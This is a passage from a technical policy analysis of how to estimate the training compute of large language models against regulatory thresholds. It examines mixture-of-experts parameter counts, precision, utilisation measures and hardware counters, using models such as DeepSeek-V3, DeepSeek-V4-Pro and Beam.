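| 6.2 to 7 | Attention included, with sequences no longer than the width |
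| About 8 | Full recomputation included, or longer sequences |
| 10 or more | Attention on very long sequences |

For the detailed Llama 3.1 405B count, the result is 6.4. The test works best on pre-training alone, because adding generated tokens to D lowers the result towards 2. A developer that used a lot of reinforcement learning could also get a normal-looking 6 from two errors that offset each other.

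## Counting mixture-of-experts and other sparse models

For a dense model, the developer can use the total parameter count as N in 6ND. Many of the largest open models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters on each token. Using the total count for such a model can overstate training compute by a factor of more than 40.

### How a router chooses experts

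Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many of these blocks, called experts, in each layer. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token, and the model sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Some models also have a shared expert that every token uses, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains.

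*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a very large open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert. In each layer, a token uses six of the routed experts and the shared one. The model stores 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token.

Other tokens go to other experts, so a large batch uses all of them. Counting every parameter would still overstate the compute, because each routed expert receives on average one token in 64, and the chips do no arithmetic with its parameters for the other 63. If DeepSeek doubled the number of experts and still used six per token, the stored parameters would almost double, while the operations per token would hardly change.

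### Total or active parameters

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters for V3, DeepSeek's previous generation, with 37 billion active, and 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens. With total parameters as N, 6ND gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. With active parameters, it gives 3.3 × 10^24, about 18 times less. DeepSeek's chips could not have performed 6.0 × 10^25 operations in the reported training time.

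The table adds V4-Pro and two other recent models, from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It covers pre-training only.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND with total (FLOP) | 6ND with active (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
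| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 3.2 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

Counting total parameters instead of active parameters moves all four from below the EU's 10^25 threshold to above it, and puts two of them above the 10^26 threshold in the US states as well.

The European Commission's version of 6ND uses total parameters, but only for dense models. For other models, the developer has to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which in effect counts only active parameters. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend using active parameters.

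A developer has no reason to use the total parameter count for its own model, but a company that modifies the model might, because the total gives a higher limit. One-third of V3's training compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by active parameters and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP by total parameters. A modification that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be over the first limit but under the second. The reviewer can catch this by checking which parameter count the company used.

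A training compute figure should include only operations that took place, even though a mixture-of-experts model's inactive parameters also make it better. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) argues that mixture-of-experts models match or beat dense ones with about a tenth of the computation, which is a reason to doubt that one compute threshold suits both designs.

### Which parameters count as active

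Developers don't agree on which parameters count as "active". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) counts the output layer but not the input embedding table, which gives the larger model 5.13 billion active parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) counts both, which would give the same model 5.71 billion. Leaving out both, as Kaplan and colleagues did for dense models, would give 4.55 billion. The highest count is 25% above the lowest because the input embedding table and output layer are large compared with the few experts each token uses. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, including the input embedding raises the active count by 13%, from 3.31 to 3.75 billion.

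OpenAI's convention best matches the arithmetic, as it does for a dense model. A developer's own documents can be unclear about which tables a count includes. One version of DeepSeek's *README WEIGHTS*, a file that describes V3's parameters, gives 36.7 billion active parameters including both tables. Another version in DeepSeek's repository gives 36.6 billion including only the output layer. Both can't be right, because the figures differ by 0.1 billion and each table has 0.9 billion parameters. Adding up the component sizes in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), with eight routed experts and one shared expert per token, gives 36.6 billion with the output layer and 37.6 billion with both tables.

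DeepSeek gives V4.1-Flash 8 billion active parameters for reading a prompt, which uses about half of its layers, and 16 billion for writing an answer, which uses all of them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict every token, so every token goes through all the layers and 16 billion is the right N. Using 8 billion would halve the compute figure to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The model's total parameter count in the table also includes 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which take almost no arithmetic, much like an input embedding.

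### Attention when few parameters are active

When a developer makes the experts sparse without reducing attention, attention takes a larger share of the remaining operations. For example, MiniMax-M2 uses full attention in all 62 layers. At a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, counting attention with the formula for dense models adds 16% to its 6ND figure, even after halving for masked pairs, compared with 4% for Llama 3.1 405B.

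*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives V3's computation as about 250 billion operations per token. Counting six operations for each of its 37 billion active parameters gives 222 billion. Attention on sequences of about 4,000 tokens would explain nearly all of the difference, if its computation is halved because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. V3's pre-training comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP using the paper's figure and 3.3 × 10^24 using the parameter count.

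### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, part by part

V4-Pro is a useful test because its 6ND figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is only 3% below the EU threshold. Based on the dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4*, the model has about 48.8 billion active parameters if the output layer is counted, and 49.8 billion if the input embedding is counted too. DeepSeek's figure of 49 billion therefore appears to follow OpenAI's convention.

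The router takes very little computation. It has about 0.16 billion parameters, and the first three layers assign experts by a fixed rule, without a learned router. The Frontier Model Forum lists routers among the parts a developer may leave out under its 5% allowance. The shared expert is much larger, at about 4 billion parameters across all layers. Every token uses it, but a count of "selected experts" could miss it.

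DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro with a module that predicts one more token ahead. The module's own layer and its extra pass through the output layer use about 1.8 billion active parameters, which the 49 billion figure doesn't include. For V3, *README WEIGHTS* lists a similar module separately, with 1.5 billion active parameters. The module's operations should count toward training compute, like those of extra heads in a dense model.

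Attention in V4-Pro takes less compute than in most models of its size. In about half of the layers, the model compresses every four earlier tokens into one entry, and in the rest it compresses every 128. Each layer also attends to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Training started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and increased to a million, but DeepSeek doesn't give the number of tokens at each length. If all the sequences had been 4,000 tokens long, attention would add about 6%. DeepSeek also prevented attention between documents packed into one sequence, so with documents of about 1,000 tokens, attention would add only 3%, though the longer sequences raise that share.

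Some training software gives each expert a fixed number of places per batch, called its capacity. If too many tokens choose the same expert, the software drops the excess, and those tokens skip that expert. If too few do, it fills the empty places with padding. V3 dropped no tokens, according to the online primer *DeepSeek V3*, and DeepSeek doesn't describe a fixed capacity for V4-Pro, so the last two rows below are hypothetical.

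| Change to the 6ND count for V4-Pro | Effect (FLOP) | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Leave out the shared expert | −8.0 × 10^23 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| Leave out the router | −3 × 10^22 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Leave out the output layer | −1.8 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Add the input embedding | +1.8 × 10^23 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Add the prediction module | +3.6 × 10^23 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
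| Add attention, at 3 to 6% | +2.9 to 6.1 × 10^23 | 1.00 to 1.03 × 10^25 |
| Subtract 2% of expert assignments as dropped | −1.0 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Add 25% padding in the routed experts | +1.2 × 10^24 | 1.09 × 10^25 |

Adding both the prediction module and attention gives about 1.04 to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Rounding in the 49 billion figure could shift this by about 1%, which isn't enough to bring it under. Any later training that counts would raise it further.

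The plain 6ND figure is 6 to 9% below this fuller count. That gap exceeds the Forum's 5% tolerance but is well within the Commission's 30% margin. A developer that had done only the simple calculation could therefore report 9.7 × 10^24 in good faith. A developer that had also done the fuller count would find it hard to argue that it didn't know it had met the threshold.

A developer can defend leaving out padding in the experts, just as it can for padding in ordinary batches. An architecture-based count omits this padding automatically, while a hardware-based count may include it. The reviewer should ask for the capacity setting and the share of dropped tokens, especially if the developer subtracted the dropped tokens but ignored the padding.

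### Structured sparsity and dropout

Nvidia chips can also skip individual parameters. In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, and the chip skips the multiplications by zero. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters. For the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model, this would halve the 6ND figure from 9 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

However, the saving may not apply to all of training. If the chips use the pattern only in the forward pass, they save one of the six operations per parameter, and the figure is 7.5 × 10^24. If they also use it to pass the error back through the layers, they save two, and the figure is 6 × 10^24. The pattern doesn't reduce the last two operations, which calculate how to change each parameter, because they multiply values that it doesn't set to zero. A developer that removes parameters only after training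 saves no training compute. The reviewer should therefore ask which calculations used the pattern and when.

Dropout doesn't usually lower the operation count. It sets a random share of the values passing through the model to zero at each training step, so that the model doesn't rely too much on any of them, but the chips normally still carry out the multiplications involving those zeros. A developer using 10% dropout can't deduct 10% of its operations unless its software skipped them.

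### One-bit networks and the 0.16 coefficient

In the BitNet design, most parameters take only the values +1 and −1 when the model uses them. Multiplying by such a parameter only keeps or flips the sign of the input, so the chip only has to add or subtract. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in 6ND could fall to as little as 0.16. For the hypothetical model, this would give 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24.

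The 0.16 coefficient comes from energy use. In the example given, a 16-bit multiplication and addition together take 7.66 picojoules, while the BitNet equivalents take 0.20, or 38.3 times less. Dividing six by 38.3 gives 0.16. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. The same passage reports energy savings from 8.8 to 38.8 times, which would put the coefficient between 0.68 and 0.15, and a new generation of chips could change it again.

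Counting the operations, the hypothetical model would take 6.0 to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, at least 25 times the suggested figure. In the forward pass, the chip does one addition per parameter instead of a multiplication and an addition, so the coefficient falls from six to five. If the chip also uses the one-bit parameters to pass the error back, the coefficient falls to four. The remaining backward operations still multiply ordinary numbers. If the chip has no special support for one-bit parameters and does ordinary multiplications, the coefficient stays at six.

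The 0.16 coefficient also conflicts with the rest of the JRC study. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations actually performed, and in their annex they count all operations equally, whatever their precision. In a footnote, they describe 0.16ND as an estimate for inference (running a trained model), although they derive it from the coefficient of six used for training. A reviewer should reject a figure based on 0.16ND.

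Developers can also discount operations by their precision. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes a chart comparing the cost of running DeepSeek's models, which counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. This is reasonable for comparing running costs, because chips can be faster at lower precision, but the European Commission rules it out for training compute. Otherwise, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 8-bit operations would be reported at 8 × 10^24, under the EU threshold. A reviewer who takes a FLOP figure from a developer's chart should check whether it discounts low-precision operations.

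### What the law calls an operation

The formats in DeepSeek's chart are all floating-point, so operations in them count under every definition discussed here. Training in integer formats is less straightforward. Integers can represent a model's values if the software stores a separate scale for each group of integers.

The EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Under that wording, multiplying an integer parameter by a floating-point input counts, but multiplying two integers doesn't. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a third of them in a forward pass that uses only integers. Counting only floating-point operations gives 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

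The European Commission's instruction to count "all operations" equally contradicts the developer's argument, but its guidelines can't change the Act's definition. The argument is therefore stronger than the guidelines alone suggest. It is still risky, because the Act is also meant to count the computation behind a model's capabilities, and doing the same calculations with integers doesn't reduce that computation. The Commission could also designate the model without settling the question.

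California's SB 53 avoids most of this problem by counting integer or floating-point operations. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting all numerical operations equally, and mentions both integer and floating-point formats. Neither approach fully covers networks with one-bit inputs and parameters. A chip can process 64 pairs of these values with one logical instruction and then count the matching bits. A developer might count that as one or two operations, while a reviewer might count 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

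| Calculation | EU AI Act definition | California | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating-point multiplication | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Integer parameter times floating-point input | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Integer times integer | Doesn't count if read literally | Counts | Counts |
| Logical instruction on packed one-bit values | Doesn't count if read literally | Unclear how many | Unclear how many |

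A regulator could close these gaps by counting a multiplication and an addition for each pair of values combined, whatever number format or instruction the chip uses. For a BitNet-style model, that would give six operations per active parameter, where the chips may have done only four or five. The overstatement is acceptable because developers couldn't get around the rule by changing the number format.

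## Estimating from chips, hours and utilisation

The other permitted method, the hardware-based one, starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Multiplying 10,000 chips, 30 days, 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation gives 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP for the invented run. A developer can state each of the four terms in more than one way. The largest errors come from combining mismatched values, such as utilisation from one period and hours from another.

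### Chips and hours

A long training run stops many times. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) details the interruptions in training Beam, an open mixture-of-experts model. Pre-training ran on 6,144 Nvidia B300 chips over 21.9 days, but the company used the cluster for something else for 1.7 of those days. The job also had to recover 103 times. After a typical failure, training took about 10 minutes to resume, and the chips took roughly another half hour to get back to 90% of their usual speed. Training steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the 21.9 days.

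*MoFa* (2025) presents a way to predict training time and divides the total into effective training, initialisation, fault recovery and checkpoint saving. A developer can include or exclude the last three, as long as utilisation is averaged over the same period. The European Commission asks for this match when it defines utilisation as the average "for the duration of use".

Reflection AI gives two values for Beam's model FLOP utilisation in pre-training: 21% when the job was running steadily and 18% averaged over all steps, including the slow ones after a restart. Neither value covers the time when training had stopped. With the company's peak speed of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, the possible combinations include these:

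| Time counted | Model FLOP utilisation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All 21.9 days | 21% | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| 20.2 days, without the other uses | 18% | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 16.9 days, steps that contributed | 18% | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The first figure is about 50% higher than the third because it includes operations for hours in which the chips weren't training Beam. The third figure matches time and utilisation best. A developer can also underestimate the compute by deducting the stoppages twice. Beam's utilisation averaged about 14% over all 21.9 days, which already accounts for the stoppages, and combining that average with only 16.9 days gives 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

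The number of chips also has to match the utilisation and chip speed. If the developer counts spare chips that stood idle, the utilisation must be an average that includes them. Nvidia sells some of its recent chips in pairs, and a developer that counts pairs but uses the speed of a single chip halves the result.

Erben and colleagues would let developers report averages instead of a log for every chip, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour. That is reasonable if the developer also states which hours and chips each average covers.

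### Peak speed

A chip has several peak speeds. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) calculate the 16-bit peak for Nvidia's H100 in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. The chip has 132 processing units, each of which can carry out 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the three gives 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The speed doubles for 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia also advertises double the speed for the 2:4 sparsity pattern.

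| H100 peak speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Dense | With 2:4 sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

A developer that quotes 1,979 could therefore mean either of two things. Ordinary training calls for the dense column, and Epoch AI considers the sparse figures relevant only for running a finished model. Even a developer that trained with the sparsity pattern should use the dense speed if it counts only operations on non-zero parameters, because the advertised sparse speed includes multiplications that the chip skips.

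The European Commission doesn't specify a number format for the peak speed. Its example with H100s uses 989 teraFLOP/s, the dense 16-bit value. A developer that trained in 8-bit could use the same value and get the right answer, but only if it also calculated utilisation as a share of the 16-bit peak.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that H100s training DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit reached 368 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, which is 37% of the 16-bit peak or 19% of the 8-bit peak. Applying the 19% to the 16-bit peak would halve the estimated speed to 184 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and applying the 37% to the 8-bit peak would double it. For the invented run, these mismatches would turn 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP into 5.2 × 10^24 or 2.1 × 10^25. A reviewer can avoid the problem by asking for the achieved FLOP/s per chip, not just a percentage.

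Many developers mix number formats within one run. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak from the time the chip would need at full speed for the operations in each format. If half of the operations are 16-bit and half are 8-bit, the effective peak of an H100 is 1,319 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A simple average of the two speeds gives 1,484 × 10^12, which is 12.5% too high, because the chip spends twice as long on the 16-bit half.

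Erben and colleagues offer simpler advice on mixed precision. Within one training run, the developer can ignore the small amount of 32-bit arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. If several models share a chip and use different formats, the developer should use the peak speed of the smallest format and accept a possible overestimate. Overestimating is cautious when a developer is close to a threshold, but not when a company is estimating the original model's compute for the EU's one-third test.

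The exact version of the chip matters less, but it can still change the outcome in a close case. Reflection AI uses 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s for its B300s, while Nvidia's GB200, from the same Blackwell generation, has a peak of 2,500 × 10^12. If a developer writes only "Blackwell", the compute estimate could differ by 11% depending on which of these chips is assumed.

### Three quantities called utilisation

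Engineers use the word "utilisation" for three different measurements.

- **Time busy** is the share of time in which the chip is running any program at all. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports this as "GPU utilisation".
- **Hardware FLOP utilisation** is the number of operations the chip carried out, including recomputation, as a share of what it could have done at peak speed.
- **Model FLOP utilisation** is the same share, but counts only the operations the model needs for its forward and backward passes.

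*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that time busy measures activity, not efficiency. A chip waiting for data in the middle of a program still counts as busy, so this measure can exceed 90% while the chip does less than half the arithmetic it could.

For the invented run, a time busy of 95% would give these results:

| Utilisation used | Value | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
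| Time busy | 95% | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation | 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Model FLOP utilisation | 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The European Commission does not define "GPU utilisation". Read literally, the term is closest to time busy, which would more than double the figure. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant this, because its examples assume 50%, which would be a strangely low time busy for a large training run. It could have meant either of the other two measures, which put the invented run on opposite sides of 10^25.

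Model FLOP utilisation leaves out recomputation, which need not count. But many developers calculate it from 6ND, so it can also leave out attention, which should count. A developer can get a more accurate figure by starting from hardware FLOP utilisation and subtracting the recomputation. If the chips repeated the whole forward pass, this means multiplying the hardware-based figure by three-quarters.

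### Assuming a value

People who don't have a measured utilisation have to assume one. Epoch AI suggests 30% for large language models. The European Commission used 50% in its examples, and Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60%. For the invented run, 30% gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 50% gives 1.3 × 10^25. The 20 to 60% range gives 5.2 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, a factor of three.

Recent reports contain values across most of that range and below it.

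| Workload | Reported utilisation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA, an older language model | 56.5%, type not stated | Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3, pre-training | 41%, model FLOP | Ettinger and colleagues |
| 608 training jobs on H100s, average | 25%, model FLOP | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Beam, pre-training | 18 to 21%, model FLOP | Reflection AI |
| Beam, training on contexts of 32,000 tokens | 13.7%, model FLOP | Reflection AI |
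| Beam, training on contexts of 512,000 tokens | 7.7%, model FLOP | Reflection AI |

The last two values are low partly because Reflection AI leaves attention out of the calculation. Attention made up about 2% of the operations in pre-training, but it can take a larger share when sequences are long.

A developer that assumes 30% utilisation for a run that achieved 40% lowers its compute figure by a quarter. Published values vary so much that it could find a precedent for almost any assumption. Assuming a value is reasonable before training starts, or for another company's model, but hard to justify for a developer's own finished run.

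Using a single utilisation value for all stages can cause an even larger error. For Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection AI used up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for generating answers, over about four weeks. If all these chips had run throughout at the 18% utilisation from pre-training, and at the same peak speed, this stage would have taken about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. But utilisation is much lower during generation, at about 1% in the Olmo test. With 14% for the training chips and an assumed 2% for the generation chips, the estimate falls to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A reviewer should therefore ask for a separate utilisation figure for each stage, and for separate generation and training figures within reinforcement learning.

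### Why model FLOP utilisation cannot check 6ND

Suppose a developer reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP from the architecture-based method and supports it with a hardware-based estimate of 9.0 × 10^24. This looks like strong confirmation, but it may be the same calculation done twice. Developers usually work out model FLOP utilisation like this:

model FLOP utilisation = 6ND / (number of chips × time × peak speed)

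Putting this into the hardware formula gives

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × 6ND / (number of chips × time × peak speed) = 6ND

The chips, the time and the peak speed all cancel. If the developer had used double the correct peak speed in both places, the utilisation would have come out at 17% instead of 35%, and the result would still be 9.0 × 10^24. An error in the token count carries through to the result. If the model processed 17 trillion tokens but the developer entered 15 trillion, the utilisation would be too low by exactly the amount that reproduces the wrong total.

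The two figures can differ slightly if the utilisation comes from only part of the run. Reflection AI calculates Beam's utilisation from six operations per active parameter, so the third figure in the table for Beam should be close to 6ND, and it is within 10%. The remaining difference comes from rounding and the choice of hours, so it isn't evidence of how many operations the chips carried out.

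Hardware FLOP utilisation has the same flaw if the developer calculates it by replacing the six in the formula with eight to allow for recomputation. It is independent of the formula only if it was measured on the chips.

This weakens one of the main checks that Erben and colleagues propose. They want regulators to compare a developer's hardware-based and architecture-based figures and treat a large difference as a warning sign. But they also list model FLOP utilisation among the records a developer should supply for the hardware-based figure. A developer that supplies only this measure of utilisation will always pass the check. The comparison would work if the regulator also required a utilisation figure that doesn't depend on N or D.

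### Measuring operations on the chip

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that record how often their tensor cores, the circuits for multiplying matrices, are at work. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, turn these readings into a measure of hardware FLOP utilisation:

utilisation ≈ share of cycles with tensor cores active × actual clock speed / maximum clock speed

Clock speed matters because a chip under heavy load slows down to limit its power use and temperature. In one test, an H100 multiplying large matrices averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, although its tensor cores can run at 1.83 billion. If the tensor cores are active in half of the cycles at the slower speed, the utilisation is 37%, not 50%. The calculation doesn't require the parameter count or the token count, and developers can collect the readings without changing their training software.

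Pedersen and colleagues compared this measure with the model FLOP utilisation that the training software reported for 608 jobs using 8 to 5,888 chips. Both averaged 25%, but for a typical job they differed by 6 percentage points, or about a quarter of the value. They agreed better on large jobs. In the groups of jobs using 768 chips or more, the average difference ranged from 2 to 12% of the reported value, well within the European Commission's 30% margin.

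Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the software. It reported 54% utilisation for one mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in the company, but the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that the experts worked on wider inputs than they did, so it overcounted the operations by a factor of about three. After the correction, it reported 18%. An architecture-based figure from the same software would have had the same error, and a hardware-based estimate using the 54% would have appeared to confirm it.

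For one video model, the software reported 26% utilisation while the chip's counters showed 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and including it raised the result to 33%. The 26% figure may still be the right one for estimating training compute. The counters also include padding, which the chip adds to matrices that don't fit its fixed block sizes. Padding adds 2 to 3% on average for large matrices with suitable dimensions.

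The main weakness of the counters for a legal threshold is that they don't record the number format. They measure how busy the tensor cores were, but an 8-bit operation takes half as long as a 16-bit one. To convert utilisation to FLOP, the developer has to choose a peak speed, and using the 16-bit speed for a run that was mostly 8-bit would nearly halve the result. A reviewer who gets counter readings should also ask what share of the operations used each format.

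A profiler avoids that problem by recording the instructions themselves. *Pagoda* (2025) describes how to do this with Nvidia's Nsight Compute, which counts additions, multiplications and combined multiply-adds. The user adds these up, counting each multiply-add as two operations. Each tensor core instruction covers many operations, so those counts also need a conversion factor that depends on the chip. Profiling slows training down, so developers normally profile a few steps and multiply the average count per step by the total number of steps. This gives the right total if the profiled steps are typical, but a short profile from the start of pre-training would miss the longer sequences that often come later.

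### Estimating from power use

Counters and profilers both run on the developer's own machines. Arithmetic uses electricity, which is easier for an outsider to measure. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could infer chip-hours from the energy a developer reports. That would check two of the four terms, the number of chips and the hours, but not the utilisation.

A recent experiment went further and estimated the operations directly. The researcher ran 88 small training jobs on two Nvidia V100s, an older type of data-centre chip, using random text and varying the models' width and depth, the sequence length and the batch size. The researcher used about two-thirds of the jobs to work out how much energy an operation takes, and the rest to test the estimates. Estimates from power alone had a median error of 12.9%. A simple linear estimate that also included memory traffic and the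 data passing between the chips was slightly worse, at 15.1%. A small neural network that used all of the signals reduced the error to 10.4%.

The researcher then tried to fool the method with unusual model designs and very large batches. The median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% below the true count. The neural network had been the most accurate on jobs that weren't designed to fool it, but it was the easiest to mislead. Pausing the training for six seconds at three points made the monitoring software record one job as four, each of which could appear to be below a threshold.

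With errors of this size, the method can detect a figure that is wrong by a factor of two, but not whether training a model took 9 or 11 × 10^24 FLOP. The experiment was also far from real training conditions, with two chips instead of thousands and only 16-bit numbers. The method needed test jobs with known operation counts on the same hardware. Training in 8-bit takes less energy per operation, so an estimate calibrated on 16-bit jobs would probably be too low.

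*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each chip to record how much computation went into every intermediate result and pass that record on with the result. Adding up these records, from the first random parameters to the finished model, would count only the operations that led to the final weights. No current counter can do this, but the method would require new hardware.

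### What a total for the chips includes

Utilisation measured on the chips covers all the work they did, including work that an architecture-based estimate can easily miss, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning, searching through possible moves in a game, and attention over long sequences. It also covers training steps that the developer discarded after a failure. The developer doesn't need a formula for any of this, so the method still works when the training technique is new.

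An estimate from chips, hours and utilisation can't show what the operations were for. If a developer tests its model on the same chips between training steps, the counters record both. They would also have recorded whatever Reflection AI did with its cluster during the 1.7 days when it wasn't training Beam. Separating such work requires a log of which job ran on which chips and when. Even a log isn't enough if two models share a chip at the same time, and Erben and colleagues conclude that developers would have to run the work that counts towards the reported figure on separate hardware. The estimate also omits the compute used to generate synthetic data with another company's model, because the developer has no access to the chips that produced it.

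Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend the hardware-based method as the main one for regulation. They argue that it is simple, doesn't depend on the training technique, and lets the developer keep its model design and dataset size secret. Cloud companies could also confirm the number of chips and the hours from their billing records. These are good reasons to trust the first two terms of the formula. The secrecy argument holds for utilisation only if the developer measures it with counters, because anyone checking a model FLOP utilisation needs the parameter and token counts that the developer wanted to protect.

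Their recommendation also assumes a rule that doesn't exclude particular techniques. They advise against such exclusions because chip logs don't show how much compute each technique used. The European Commission does exclude several, so a developer that starts from the total compute for its chips can subtract the compute used by each excluded technique, but each amount subtracted is an estimate. Reviewers should ask for the total before subtractions, and the amount and reason for each one.

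In their annex, Erben and colleagues instead recommend calculating both figures and reporting their harmonic mean, a type of average that lies closer to the lower value. For the invented run, the harmonic mean of 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 is 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. An average makes sense when two measurements of the same quantity differ by chance, but here the higher figure includes operations that the lower one leaves out. The reviewer should find out what those operations were and whether the rule counts them.

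## Comparing the two methods on published models

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to calculate training compute both ways. Erben and colleagues found 23 models in Epoch AI's database with enough published information, and compared the two figures for each. The figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The R², which measures how closely one set of figures follows the other, was 0.897, where 1 is a perfect fit.

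Erben and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results when all the inputs are known. That is fair for studying how compute has grown over decades, but a factor of 1.4 is large for a legal threshold. If two estimates differed by that much and a developer reported the lower one when the higher one was correct, the report would fall outside the European Commission's 30% margin.

The spread is also wider than the average suggests. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of two. If their own average of 1.4 comes from dividing the larger figure by the smaller for each model, the methods must have differed by more than a factor of two on at least one of the 23 models, because ratios between 1 and 2 that average 1.4 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5. The high R² is weak evidence that the methods agree. If it comes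 from a fitted line, it would be 1 even if one method gave exactly double the other for every model.

The sample probably also makes the methods look better than they are. It includes only models whose developers disclosed the inputs needed for the estimates, which excludes most leading commercial models. Some of the utilisation values may also have been calculated using 6ND, which would guarantee that the two figures agree for those models.

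Epoch AI labels each of its compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which correspond to 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction. A confident estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has a 90% interval from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI uses the "confident" label even when the developer has reported every input, and also when only the utilisation is missing, because it expects utilisation to be between 30 and 50% for a language model.

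Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because a hardware-based estimate usually relies on an assumed utilisation rate. *Please Report Your Compute*, a short opinion article for computer scientists, also describes counting operations as generally more accurate. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation, but for reasons other than accuracy.

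### The Commission's Model H

To justify its 10^23 FLOP threshold, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models, most with between one and four billion parameters. The highest estimate was 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, for Model H, a language model with a billion parameters. The Commission calculated this figure from the 370,000 H100 hours listed on the model's card, assuming 50% utilisation.

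Model H is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B. Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, the model card, has the same number of hours on the same type of chip. Meta also gives the model's size, 1.23 billion parameters, and says it trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. With those inputs, 6ND gives

6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure. It would make Model H the lowest of the eight instead of the highest, and put it below the threshold it was meant to help justify. The list would still support the threshold, since only one other model in it is below 10^23 FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, rounds Model H's parameter count down to one billion and gets 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The published estimates for Model H therefore differ by a factor of 12.

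The two methods agree only if the chips averaged a model FLOP utilisation of about 5%. That is possible, since *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training models, mentions cases below 10%. But the model's small size isn't enough to explain such low utilisation. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes training models with 93 to 590 million parameters on H100s. Utilisation averaged 35.7% for those with a single expert per layer, which are essentially dense, and 22.0% for those with 32 experts. Attention doesn't explain the gap either, because in the earlier example of a model with about a billion parameters, it added a third to the count, not a factor of ten.

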